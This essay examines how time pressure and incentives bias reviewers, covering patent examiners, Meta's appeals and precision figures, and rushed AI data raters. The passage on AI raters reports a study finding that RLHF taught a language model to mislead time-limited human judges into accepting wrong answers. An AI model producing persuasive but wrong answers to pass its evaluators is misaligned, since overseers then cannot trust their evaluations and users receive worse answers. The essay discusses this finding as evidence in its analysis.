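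More grants would be an improvement if junior examiners had been rejecting good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman tested this on about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44 percent of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

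That drop is large given how few patents caused it. Suppose an examiner used to grant 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices allowed 48 percent of those, or about 29. She now grants 70, and both offices allow 41 percent, which is again about 29. Almost none of the ten extra patents would have succeeded abroad. These round numbers are close to the study's but only illustrative, because inventors who apply on three continents aren't typical, and the grant rate for their applications may have risen by a different amount.

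The extra patents also seem to have caused more lawsuits. Owners took patents from GS-14 examiners to court about 63 percent more often than patents from GS-7 examiners. This comparison is less reliable because it doesn't compare the same examiner at different grades. In a draft of the same paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) also found that as an examiner's grade rose, owners generally renewed the patents she granted less often, and later patents cited them less.

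There is less sign that time pressure led to wrongful rejections. Applicants were no more likely to appeal a rejection by a hurried examiner, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell that Techrights (2019) reposted. So time pressure seems mainly to have led examiners to grant invalid patents, the equivalent of missed violations, as we would expect from the presumption of validity.

### Supervision, selection and easier cases

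Two of the promotions that reduce examiners' time per application also reduce supervision. Examiners at the upper level of GS-13 can sign their first decisions without a colleague's approval, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. Some of the rise in grant rates at those two steps could therefore come from lighter supervision. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't formally change who checks the work.

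Supervisors might still informally review an examiner's work less strictly as the examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was slacking would have no reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. This reply is weak, because obviousness rejections take the most work and someone avoiding work would skip them first. Their better argument is that grant rates later fall. Changes in supervision could explain that only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then slowly became stricter until the next one.

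The office doesn't appear to have promoted examiners because they had started granting more, since their grant rates didn't climb before a promotion. More generous examiners also don't appear to have been promoted faster. In the raw figures, examiners who took eight years or more to get from GS-12 to GS-14 granted 12 points more often than those who took three years or less. With controls for grade and other factors, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

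Better applications are also an unlikely explanation for senior examiners' results. During the study period, supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a group of eight to 15 examiners in the same field. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two features of an application that an examiner can't influence. The share that inventors had already filed in Europe and Japan didn't change meaningfully with grade, and the share from large organizations was flat from GS-11 upward. These two features can't rule out every difference between applications. The explanation would be harder to dismiss in newer data, because the USPTO told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it planned to match each application automatically to the best-suited examiner from October 2020.

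### What doubling the time would do

The 2017 paper estimates that each extra hour lowers the grant rate by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Doubling an average allowance of 17 hours would then lower it by 9 to 24 points, or 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. Doubling a GS-14 examiner's hours would return her to roughly what she had at GS-7, which is within the range of the data. A GS-7 examiner would get far more time than anyone in her field had, so the estimate for her relies on the twentieth extra hour having the same effect as the first.

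Scholars have long disagreed about whether more examination time would be worth the cost. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right to be "rationally ignorant", because few patents matter enough to reach a court and it could be cheaper to let judges throw out the bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman (2019) concluded the opposite in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. They put the cost of doubling examination time at about $660 million a year. According to Jotwell, they estimate that it would save more than $900 million a year in litigation and application costs, with roughly 80,000 fewer patents.

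The litigation savings are the least certain part of this calculation. The review gives them as more than $490 million, while IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) gives nearly $572 million. The larger figure is based on the average cost of a patent lawsuit, but suits over weak patents may cost less.

Patent office officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that extra examination time brings diminishing returns and that surveys show applicants are satisfied. But an applicant who gets a patent she shouldn't have has little reason to complain, so applicant satisfaction is a poor measure of missed violations.

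Examiners' own accounts are similar to the study's findings. For GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), auditors held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search because they lack the time. They also said they put output ahead of quality.

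### The office's current targets

The production rules for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, still give senior examiners about half as much time per application as junior ones. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) sets a standard allowance of about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology, and divides it by a factor that rises with grade. When the standard allowance is 19 hours, a GS-7 examiner gets about 27 hours and a GS-14 who can sign everything alone gets about 14.

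The same rules raised the pass mark for output from 95 to 100 percent of the target. An examiner who used to do just enough now has 5 percent less time for each application. The office also now requires supervisors to check every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out, and to review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. Because time and checking changed together, a later change in the grant rate wouldn't show the effect of either one.

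More checking of examiners' decisions was overdue. GAO found that an examiner could meet the quality standard even if every decision her supervisor reviewed contained an error, because the patent office divided the errors by all the decisions she had issued, including unreviewed ones. If she issued 133 decisions in a year and her supervisor found errors in all eight he reviewed, her error rate would be 6 percent. Doubling the reviews under the same formula would raise the highest possible rate to about 12 percent.

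The office has a strong reason to want more output. Its backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025, and inventors can wait years for an answer. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners were issuing more first decisions than the office was receiving new applications. By August the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, according to GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (2026).

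The average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025. Examiners were also leaving at a rate of 7.6 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020. Unless fewer leave, GAO doubts that the office can reach its goal of under 599,000 applications before 2031. The former officials and union representatives it interviewed thought the higher workload could keep examiners leaving. Some examiners also expect patent quality to slip, as Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*.

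### From hours to seconds

Time pressure makes patent examiners more lenient, and it should do the same to other reviewers who have to build a case before they can act. A bank analyst has to describe suspicious activity to report it, and at some dating apps a reviewer has to investigate before she can ban anyone. But time pressure could make a moderator harsher if removing a post takes fewer steps than de-ranking it.

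The size of the effect on patent examiners doesn't apply to moderators. An examiner who loses half of her 20 hours can still do a shorter search, while a moderator who loses half of her 20 seconds may not finish reading the post. But some posts break a rule so plainly that a few seconds are enough, and less time may not change the decision. Examiners also lose time in small steps over several years and can adjust to each one, whereas Hinge raised its reviewers' quota by about half at once.

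A platform could still use this method by raising quotas for different teams on different dates and comparing each reviewer's decisions before and after the increase. A second group of reviewers with no time limit could then judge a sample of the same posts, as the foreign patent offices in effect did with applications. The platform wouldn't need to wait ten years for the data, because the moderators in India judged more items in an hour than the roughly 130 applications the average examiner accounted for in the study.

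## Appeals and mistaken removals as measures of enforcement at Meta

Researchers used patent offices in Europe and Japan as a second opinion on American examiners' decisions. A social media company gets many of its second opinions through appeals, and users choose which decisions to appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published figures on appeals for years. In January 2025 it also made removing fewer posts by mistake a priority, and it has reported on the results since.

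### What an overturn rate measures

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 20 of the wrongful removals and win, and appeal 10 of the correct ones and lose. The platform has then overturned 67 percent of appealed removals and 2 percent of all removals, while the true error rate is 10 percent. A manager might overestimate her reviewers' error rate if she saw only the first figure, and underestimate it if she saw only the second.

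Both figures can also change when the reviewers' decisions don't:

| Appeals process | Appeals won | Appeals lost | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of removals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 10 | 67% | 2% | 10% |
| Easier to find | 60 | 120 | 33% | 6% | 10% |
| Almost closed | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.2% | 10% |

When the platform makes the appeal button easier to find, one overturn rate halves and the other triples, even though the reviewers have made the same mistakes.

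If appeal reviewers judge correctly, overturns establish a minimum error rate of 2 percent for the removals in the first row. To estimate the full error rate, the platform has to review a random sample of all removals again, including the ones nobody contested. In this example, a sample of 500 would give an error rate of about 10 percent, plus or minus roughly 2.6 points.

Some users don't appeal because they never hear about the removal. In the first quarter of 2024, Facebook was supposed to notify users of more than 1.1 billion removals and did so in about 81 percent of cases, according to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications*. That left around 200 million removals without a notification. The notification rate has since improved.

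Meta lets users erase a first strike for a minor violation by completing a short course on its rules. The course had removed more than two million strikes by the time Meta published *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A user who thinks her strike was unfair may take the course because it's quicker than appealing. If the strike was a mistake, it then never counts as an overturned decision.

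Meta publishes how much content users appeal and how much it restores. Dividing restored content by appealed content doesn't give an overturn rate because, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also restores posts when it finds a mistake itself or when circumstances change.

### When the person who reported a post can appeal

Missed violations enter an overturn rate only if the people who reported them can appeal, which some platforms allow. According to TSPA, these platforms may publish the results separately or add them to the overturn rate, in which case a rise could mean that reviewers have become too harsh or too lenient.

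The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives some people in the EU who report content a right to appeal. Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, requires online platforms to let people, including anyone who submitted a notice about the content, complain about a decision electronically and free of charge for at least six months. If a man reports a death threat as illegal and Facebook leaves it up, he can file a complaint, and Facebook must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds.

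The right to contest a decision is narrower for people who report posts than for people who write them. A writer can contest a removal whether the platform said the post was illegal or only that it broke the platform's rules. But *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) points out that the Act regulates only notices about illegal content. Someone who reports a lawful but cruel post under Facebook's bullying rule therefore has no clear right under the Act to contest Meta's decision. Meta may still offer an appeal, but it can decide how that appeal works.

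A reporter or author who remains dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies can't impose a binding settlement, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Digital Services Act*, though platforms must engage with them in good faith. Husovec also describes a financial incentive to decide correctly, since a platform that decides wrongly may have to reimburse the cost of the outside complaint.

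Even if users could appeal every decision, appeals would reveal only violations that someone had noticed and reported. If a scam fools everyone who sees it, no one will report it, so there will be no decision to appeal.

### Fewer mistakes as a goal

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the new approach on January 7, 2025, in the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025). He complained that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship. He accepted that Meta would miss more harmful content in exchange for wrongly removing fewer posts.

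According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excluded action against large spam attacks.

Meta made several changes at once. Its software would keep looking for illegal content and serious violations, but the company would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. It audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and gave other classifiers more information. It also raised the decision thresholds of its automated systems and, in some cases, required several layers of review before a removal.

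Better information can reduce wrong removals and missed violations together, while a higher threshold usually trades one for the other.

In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). The changes in fake account and spam removals depend on which earlier quarter is used for comparison. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that removals of fake Facebook accounts fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion in one quarter, but EMARKETER gives the figure for the first quarter of 2024 as 631 million. Spam removals were half those of the previous quarter but only 16 percent below those of a year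 earlier.

### The results up to mid-2026

Meta's later figures come from its second-quarter report, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025 despite its title, and the latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Since late 2025, the figures have included precision, the share of removals that Meta considers correct. They also include prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content.

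| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Other changes in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1 to 2 in 10 removals may be wrong | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% | Bullying on Facebook up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the changes began | up | Nudity on Instagram up, but only because of better measurement |
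| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Nudity up on both; violent content up on Instagram; bullying up on Facebook |
| Q4 2025 | Little change, except that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals | 0.15–0.16% | Nudity on Instagram up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Nudity on Facebook down from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%; violent content on Instagram up from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% |

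Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most other categories. It also reported that the amount of content users appealed and the amount it restored both fell in the first quarter of 2025. Fewer mistakes could explain these declines, but so could fewer removals.

Precision is a better measure of wrong removals than any overturn rate because Meta draws a sample from everything it removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label each sampled item as violating or not, sometimes with two people judging the same item and a third breaking ties. Meta acknowledges that labelers make mistakes and that the measure covers most, but not all, of its enforcement actions.

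Even with high precision, Meta makes many mistakes. It wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Together, that is more than half a million a day. Meta prefers to report wrong removals as a share of everything people post, which is less than one item in a thousand. That share would be small even if half of all removals were wrong, because most posts are never in danger of removal.

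### Meta's case and its critics'

The best argument for the change is that removals fell by a third to a half in some categories while prevalence barely moved in most. If the old systems had been preventing a great deal of abuse, switching some of them off should have raised prevalence. Many of the posts they removed may have been harmless or seen by almost no one. People other than Meta's political allies were also concerned about wrong removals. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission that automated moderation had caused many kinds of mistakes, some of which had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, though it hoped Meta would not relax its rules only on contested American political topics.

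Critics reply that a company that removes less content will make fewer mistaken removals, as the trade site Social Media Today has pointed out. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, then raises its threshold and removes 400, 40 of them wrongly. Mistakes fall by 73 percent, and precision rises from 85 to 90 percent. Mistakes would still have fallen by 60 percent if the platform had cut removals to 400 with no gain in precision. The higher threshold also results in 490 fewer correct removals a day, so the platform leaves up between four and five more violations for each wrong removal it avoids.

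Whether that trade is good depends on if the 490 posts are mild insults or credible threats. Meta hasn't published its equivalent of the 490 or the share of all violations that it catches. Engadget noted at the time that Meta also didn't explain how it had calculated the 50 percent fall in enforcement mistakes in the United States. The later precision figures are global, so they can't confirm the American figures. They are also close to the better end of Meta's estimate for December 2024, at which one removal in ten may have been wrong.

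Stable prevalence can hide a rise in harm to a small group of people. Suppose ten in every million views are of threats against politicians. If that number quadruples, overall prevalence rises by 0.003 percentage points, too little to show up reliably in figures that Meta rounds to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point.

To look for this kind of change, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critical of social media companies, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). An AI system classified the comments with about 79 percent accuracy, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. That makes the exact counts doubtful,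 but a steady rate of false alarms wouldn't by itself create a fourfold rise. The timing is a bigger problem, because a new president took office in the same month as Meta's changes and a gunman killed a Minnesota legislator and her husband that June. Threats might have risen a good deal under the old rules too.

Meta has given several explanations for the rise in violent content. It attributed the early 2025 increase to more sharing and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, and the second-quarter increase to those efforts alone. In the third quarter, when prevalence was about twice the first quarter's level, it mainly cited better reviewer training, which changed how people labeled the samples. For 2026 it cites real-world events. Prevalence on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, and the published figures don't show how much of that came from leaving more violent posts up.

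The effect of the training shows how much both measures depend on the labelers. A stricter labeler finds more violations among the posts people view, which raises prevalence. If she also labels removed posts, she will agree with more of the removals, which raises precision. A platform could therefore appear to have more abuse and more accurate enforcement even if its posts and removals have not changed.

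Changing the rules has a similar effect. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to prohibit. Leaving such a post up used to count as a missed violation and now counts as a correct decision. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that the reported stability therefore probably doesn't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms. This objection is strong for hateful content but weaker for nudity, where Meta did not announce a comparable change.

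Meta writes the rules, draws the samples, and hires and trains the people who label them, so its figures can't settle the dispute. An outside group could judge the same random sample of posts and removals under both the old and the new rules. That would separate posts that Meta now allows from violations that it now misses. People would still disagree about how many missed threats are acceptable in exchange for keeping harmless posts, such as jokes, online.

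### More software, fewer reviewers

Meta has also been replacing reviewers with language models, which makes its figures harder to compare over time. In 2025 it gave these models about half of its human review requests, and it planned to exceed 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta's tests suggest that the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. If so, Meta no longer has to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, has long urged it to wrongly remove fewer posts. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that the models could help with this but also carry risks.

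Employees give a much less favorable account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the Guardian the models often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some of the remaining teams have half their former staff, which makes mistakes harder to correct. According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), Meta also blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's president, the protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate. A handful of prominent mistakes can't show whether the error rate rose or fell.

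Precision also counts pieces of content, so it may be a poor measure of wrongful account bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. In June the Oversight Board raised concerns about due process in account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). If similar models decide both the ban and the appeal, a low overturn rate may mean only that both models make the same mistakes, which limits the rate's use as a test of automated systems.

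The same could happen to prevalence. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI tools would help measure it, starting with the next report. If those tools miss the same violations as the enforcement models, prevalence will look lower than it is.

### When appeals nearly stopped

In 2020, Facebook came close to the situation in the last row of the overturn table. That March it sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic, and many couldn't do their work from there. The company relied more on software and could no longer offer an appeal in every case. Users could still register their disagreement, but often nobody reviewed the decision again.

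Facebook acknowledged in its August 2020 enforcement report that there were far fewer appeals for this reason. A drop in overturned removals that spring therefore couldn't be evidence of better decisions, and Facebook had warned users to expect more mistakes.

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of items Facebook acted on as hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because the company had extended its detection software to more languages. The number of posts about suicide and self-injury it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, which Facebook blamed on a shortage of reviewers. The loss of reviewers therefore probably increased missed violations where the software still depended on them. It is much harder to tell whether it also caused more posts to be wrongly removed as hate speech, because the appeals that might have exposed these mistakes were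 missing.

### Extra review for prominent users

Meta had been trying to prevent wrong removals long before 2025, but it took the most care with posts by important people. Under a program called cross-check, if a reviewer or classifier decided that a post by a listed politician, celebrity or business partner broke the rules, the post stayed up until someone else had reviewed it. Ordinary users usually had their posts removed first and could appeal afterward.

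Requiring two reviewers to agree before removing a post reduces wrong removals, but it also misses more violations. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly remove 10 percent of harmless posts and correctly remove 90 percent of violations. If they decide independently, both would remove only 1 percent of harmless posts and 81 percent of violations, so the share of violations missed would rise from 10 percent to 19 percent.

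Cross-check review also takes time. In a 2022 policy opinion on the program, the Oversight Board found that decisions about listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Most posts get much of their audience well before then. In 2019, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down.

Meta told the Board that the program was meant to prevent mistakes, but the Board concluded that it seemed designed more directly to serve business interests. Wrongly removing a head of state's post can cause a diplomatic complaint and a day of bad press, while wrongly removing a shopkeeper's post may not even lead to an appeal. A company that responds to the complaints it hears will protect the head of state first, even if far more shopkeepers' posts are wrongly removed.

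Meta had also given the Board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without that comparison, fewer removals of celebrities' posts could mean better judgment or just more reluctance to remove them. The 2025 changes extended part of the cross-check approach to ordinary users, whose posts now sometimes go through several layers of review before Meta removes them. This is fairer, but it carries the same risk of missed violations.

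### Reviewers whose decisions get overturned

The discussion so far is about what a company does when it wants fewer mistaken removals. There is very little direct evidence that individual reviewers decide differently when overturned decisions count against them. No published study appears to compare the same reviewers with and without that penalty, and Meta's reports don't break down mistakes by reviewer.

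The threshold model from the beginning predicts that reviewers become more lenient if only authors can appeal. The effect may be modest, because only 20 of 100 wrong removals in the overturn example lead to a successful appeal. If a reviewer loses 50 units for each overturn, each wrong removal adds 10 units to her expected loss. With *a* and *b* both at 10 and equal effort, her threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If reporters can appeal too, and she is just as likely to lose 50 units for a missed violation, her threshold goes back to 0.5.

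Real reviewers may respond more strongly than this. In Hathaway's call center game, players faced a small penalty for transferring customers and avoided it more than their earnings justified. A reviewer might also learn who tends to appeal, and become more careful about removing a lawyer's posts than a teenager's. The share of her removals that are overturned would fall either way.

During the pause in appeals in 2020, reviewers no longer had to fear an overturn. The totals from those months can't show whether this made the remaining reviewers less likely to hold back, because many others had stopped working and software was making more of the decisions.

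A platform could test how overturned decisions affect reviewers by randomly dividing the reviewers into three groups. The first would never be told when their decisions were overturned, the second would be told without penalty, and the third would be told and lose points. If the second group became more accurate, overturns would be useful as feedback. If only the third group removed fewer posts, and a random sample of its decisions contained more missed violations, the penalty would be making reviewers too lenient.

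## AI raters working against task timers

When a moderator wrongly removes a post, its author may appeal. Nobody appeals when an AI rater marks a harmless answer as unsafe, because no user has lost anything. A company that relies on raters therefore lacks even the imperfect evidence of mistakes that an overturn rate provides, though it does know how long each task took.

### What raters do

AI raters judge the output of AI systems, usually as employees or contractors of a vendor. Depending on the task, a rater picks the better of two answers to a question or checks whether an answer's factual claims are true. She may also mark answers that break the developer's safety guidelines, which makes her a reviewer in the same sense as a content moderator.

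Developers use comparisons between answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt a standard formula for such choices by adding a term, *θ*, for the rater's commitment. If *r₁* and *r₂* are the true quality of the two answers, she prefers the first with probability

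1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*(*r₁* − *r₂*))).

If the first answer is better by 2 points, a fully committed rater (*θ* = 1) picks it 88 percent of the time. At *θ* = 0.5 she picks it 73 percent of the time, and at *θ* = 0 she is guessing.

In this formula, less care only adds noise. Raters still choose the better answer more often unless *θ* is zero, so a company could make up for carelessness by hiring more raters. But hurried raters may also be biased. If they only have time to notice how fluent an answer is, they will keep preferring the more fluent one, and hiring more of them won't correct that.

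### Five minutes for a task

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the timers in the most detail. The union organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, including raters, content moderators and writers, and interviewed 15 of them.

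Sixty-nine percent of those surveyed had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33 percent did so every week. It is unclear whether the last two figures cover all 160 people or only the roughly 110 with time targets.

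The union tested the survey on its own members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see and answer it, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The workers' descriptions of how their timers operate are more useful, because a rule can affect decisions regardless of how many people dislike it.

A worker for Digitive, a subcontractor of the vendor GlobalLogic, checks facts for Google projects and has five minutes per task. If a task has two 400-word answers and she reads 240 words a minute, reading them takes three minutes and 20 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds to check every claim in both.

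A worker at another vendor, Telus, described checking whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video could be three hours long, but the worker was paid for only five minutes. Two Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour, or $1.17 for five minutes. At that wage, a rater who spends ten minutes on the video effectively earns $7 an hour.

If the video contains one short bad scene, equally likely to come at any point, a rater who watches only the first five minutes will miss it 97 percent of the time. She could improve her chances by skipping around, but a timer that lets her clear a video she has hardly watched will still mainly cause missed violations.

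Skipping a task could reduce these errors if the next rater had more time or knew the subject better. A rater with the same five minutes would be just as rushed.

In *digital boss*, a blog post about a spell of AI training work, Salomons (2026) describes tools that reassigned his task to someone else when he went over the time limit. He considered himself quick with a computer but still had to rush.

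Reassigning late tasks can make labels worse even if nobody rushes. Suppose half the raters need 12 minutes for a task and get it right 90 percent of the time, while the other half need 8 minutes and get it right 70 percent of the time. Without a time limit, 80 percent of the labels are right. With a 10-minute limit, every task given to a slower rater expires and returns to the queue until a faster rater gets it. Only 70 percent of the labels are right, even though the company's records list every one as finished on time.

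### Getting paid only for a violation

Some timers could make raters too harsh. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, told the union's researchers about "adversarial probing", in which people try to get a model to break its rules. The worker said people had two hours to do this and earned nothing if the model hadn't broken its rules by then.

With ten minutes left, a worker in this position has a strong reason to submit a borderline answer as a violation. The developer may also lose evidence of the model's successes. Suppose 100 people each spend two hours on a model and 30 succeed. If only successful attempts reach the developer, its data will include the model's 30 failures but not the 70 attempts it withstood. The developer can use those 30 examples to fix weaknesses, but not to estimate how often the model fails.

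Time pressure can start with the client. Another Digitive worker said the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because they didn't have the project yet. A vendor that has to win work this way will find it hard to give raters more time, even if its managers want to.

Raters have quality scores too. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported a target of 97 percent accuracy, based on written guidance that didn't cover the wide range of answers raters had to judge. The former Outlier worker said that someone without business expertise had marked down a business specialist's work. Managers would respond to such complaints by calling it "a numbers game" and advising people to raise their average with more good work.

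Following that advice can take a lot of work. With a target of 97 percent, a rater who has one unfair mark against her in 20 tasks needs another 14 without an error to get back above it, which gives her a strong incentive to choose short, easy ones. Nobody has corrected the original mark either, so if the company uses the auditor's answer as the label, the label may be wrong.

### Rating subjects they don't know

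Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a question that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or math, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. New instructions then told raters working on Gemini, Google's AI model, to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

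One rater objected that skipping was meant to increase accuracy by passing the question to someone better qualified. Google replied that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters could still give useful feedback on things like formatting.

Google has a point if it keeps ratings of style separate from ratings of accuracy. Suppose a well-written answer gives the wrong dose of a drug and deserves 5 out of 5 for style, 5 for formatting and 1 for accuracy, an average of 3.7. If a rater who knows no medicine leaves accuracy blank, the average rises to 5, so a single overall score would make a dangerous answer look perfect.

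A timer makes this worse because a rater who doesn't know a subject needs more time to look things up. In the union's survey, 46 percent of respondents said that several times a week or more, they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey covered many vendors besides GlobalLogic, so some respondents may have been able to pass these tasks on.

### How hurried ratings can favor the worse model

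Google also told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the ratings are evaluation data rather than training data. A wrong label in training data can cause a model to learn something wrong, whereas evaluation data affects people's decisions about a model, such as whether a new version is good enough to release.

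Errors in evaluation data can still do a lot of damage. Suppose an old version of a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers. A new version makes 30, but its errors sound more plausible. Raters with plenty of time find 90 percent of the errors in both versions, or 18 and 27, so the company keeps the old version. Hurried raters find half of the old version's errors and 30 percent of the new version's. They report 10 and 9, so the company releases the worse model.

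Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can produce errors that are harder to spot. They gave people limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. A false positive here is a wrong answer that a judge accepts, so it corresponds to a missed violation.

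The study compared a model before and after RLHF and did not vary the time limit. With another ten minutes, the judges might have caught most of the extra errors or hardly any of them.

Many developers train their models on human ratings. Liu and colleagues write that engineering teams usually treat such data as the gold standard. A team that does so has little reason to ask how much time the rater had.

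### Experiments with time and effort

Experiments that give AI raters different time limits for the same answers are hard to find. The closest recent experiment comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from AI software. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

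| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown made the experts slightly less accurate when they worked alone, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and the effect across both rounds was not significant. The countdown also made them rely more on the AI, an effect that was clearer but still small. At the average levels of reliance, an expert who first estimated 30 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 50 percent would settle on 39.6 percent without the countdown and 40.8 percent with it.

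The experts sometimes started on the correct side of a clinical cutoff and moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But their average error in these cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, the difference could be partly chance.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one. In that respect, their experiment is more like AI rating than pathology. But the experts were estimating a percentage at a glance, which may be possible in ten seconds, while nobody can check the claims in a long answer that quickly.

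*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested effort instead of time. The researchers had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and planted errors in some of them. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

People who had to type the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

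The model introduced at the beginning predicts this shift in the decision threshold when one answer takes more work. A quality score would not have shown it, or would even have risen slightly. The result also strengthens the account of the moderator in India who avoided the four-step option, because here the researchers assigned the extra step at random.

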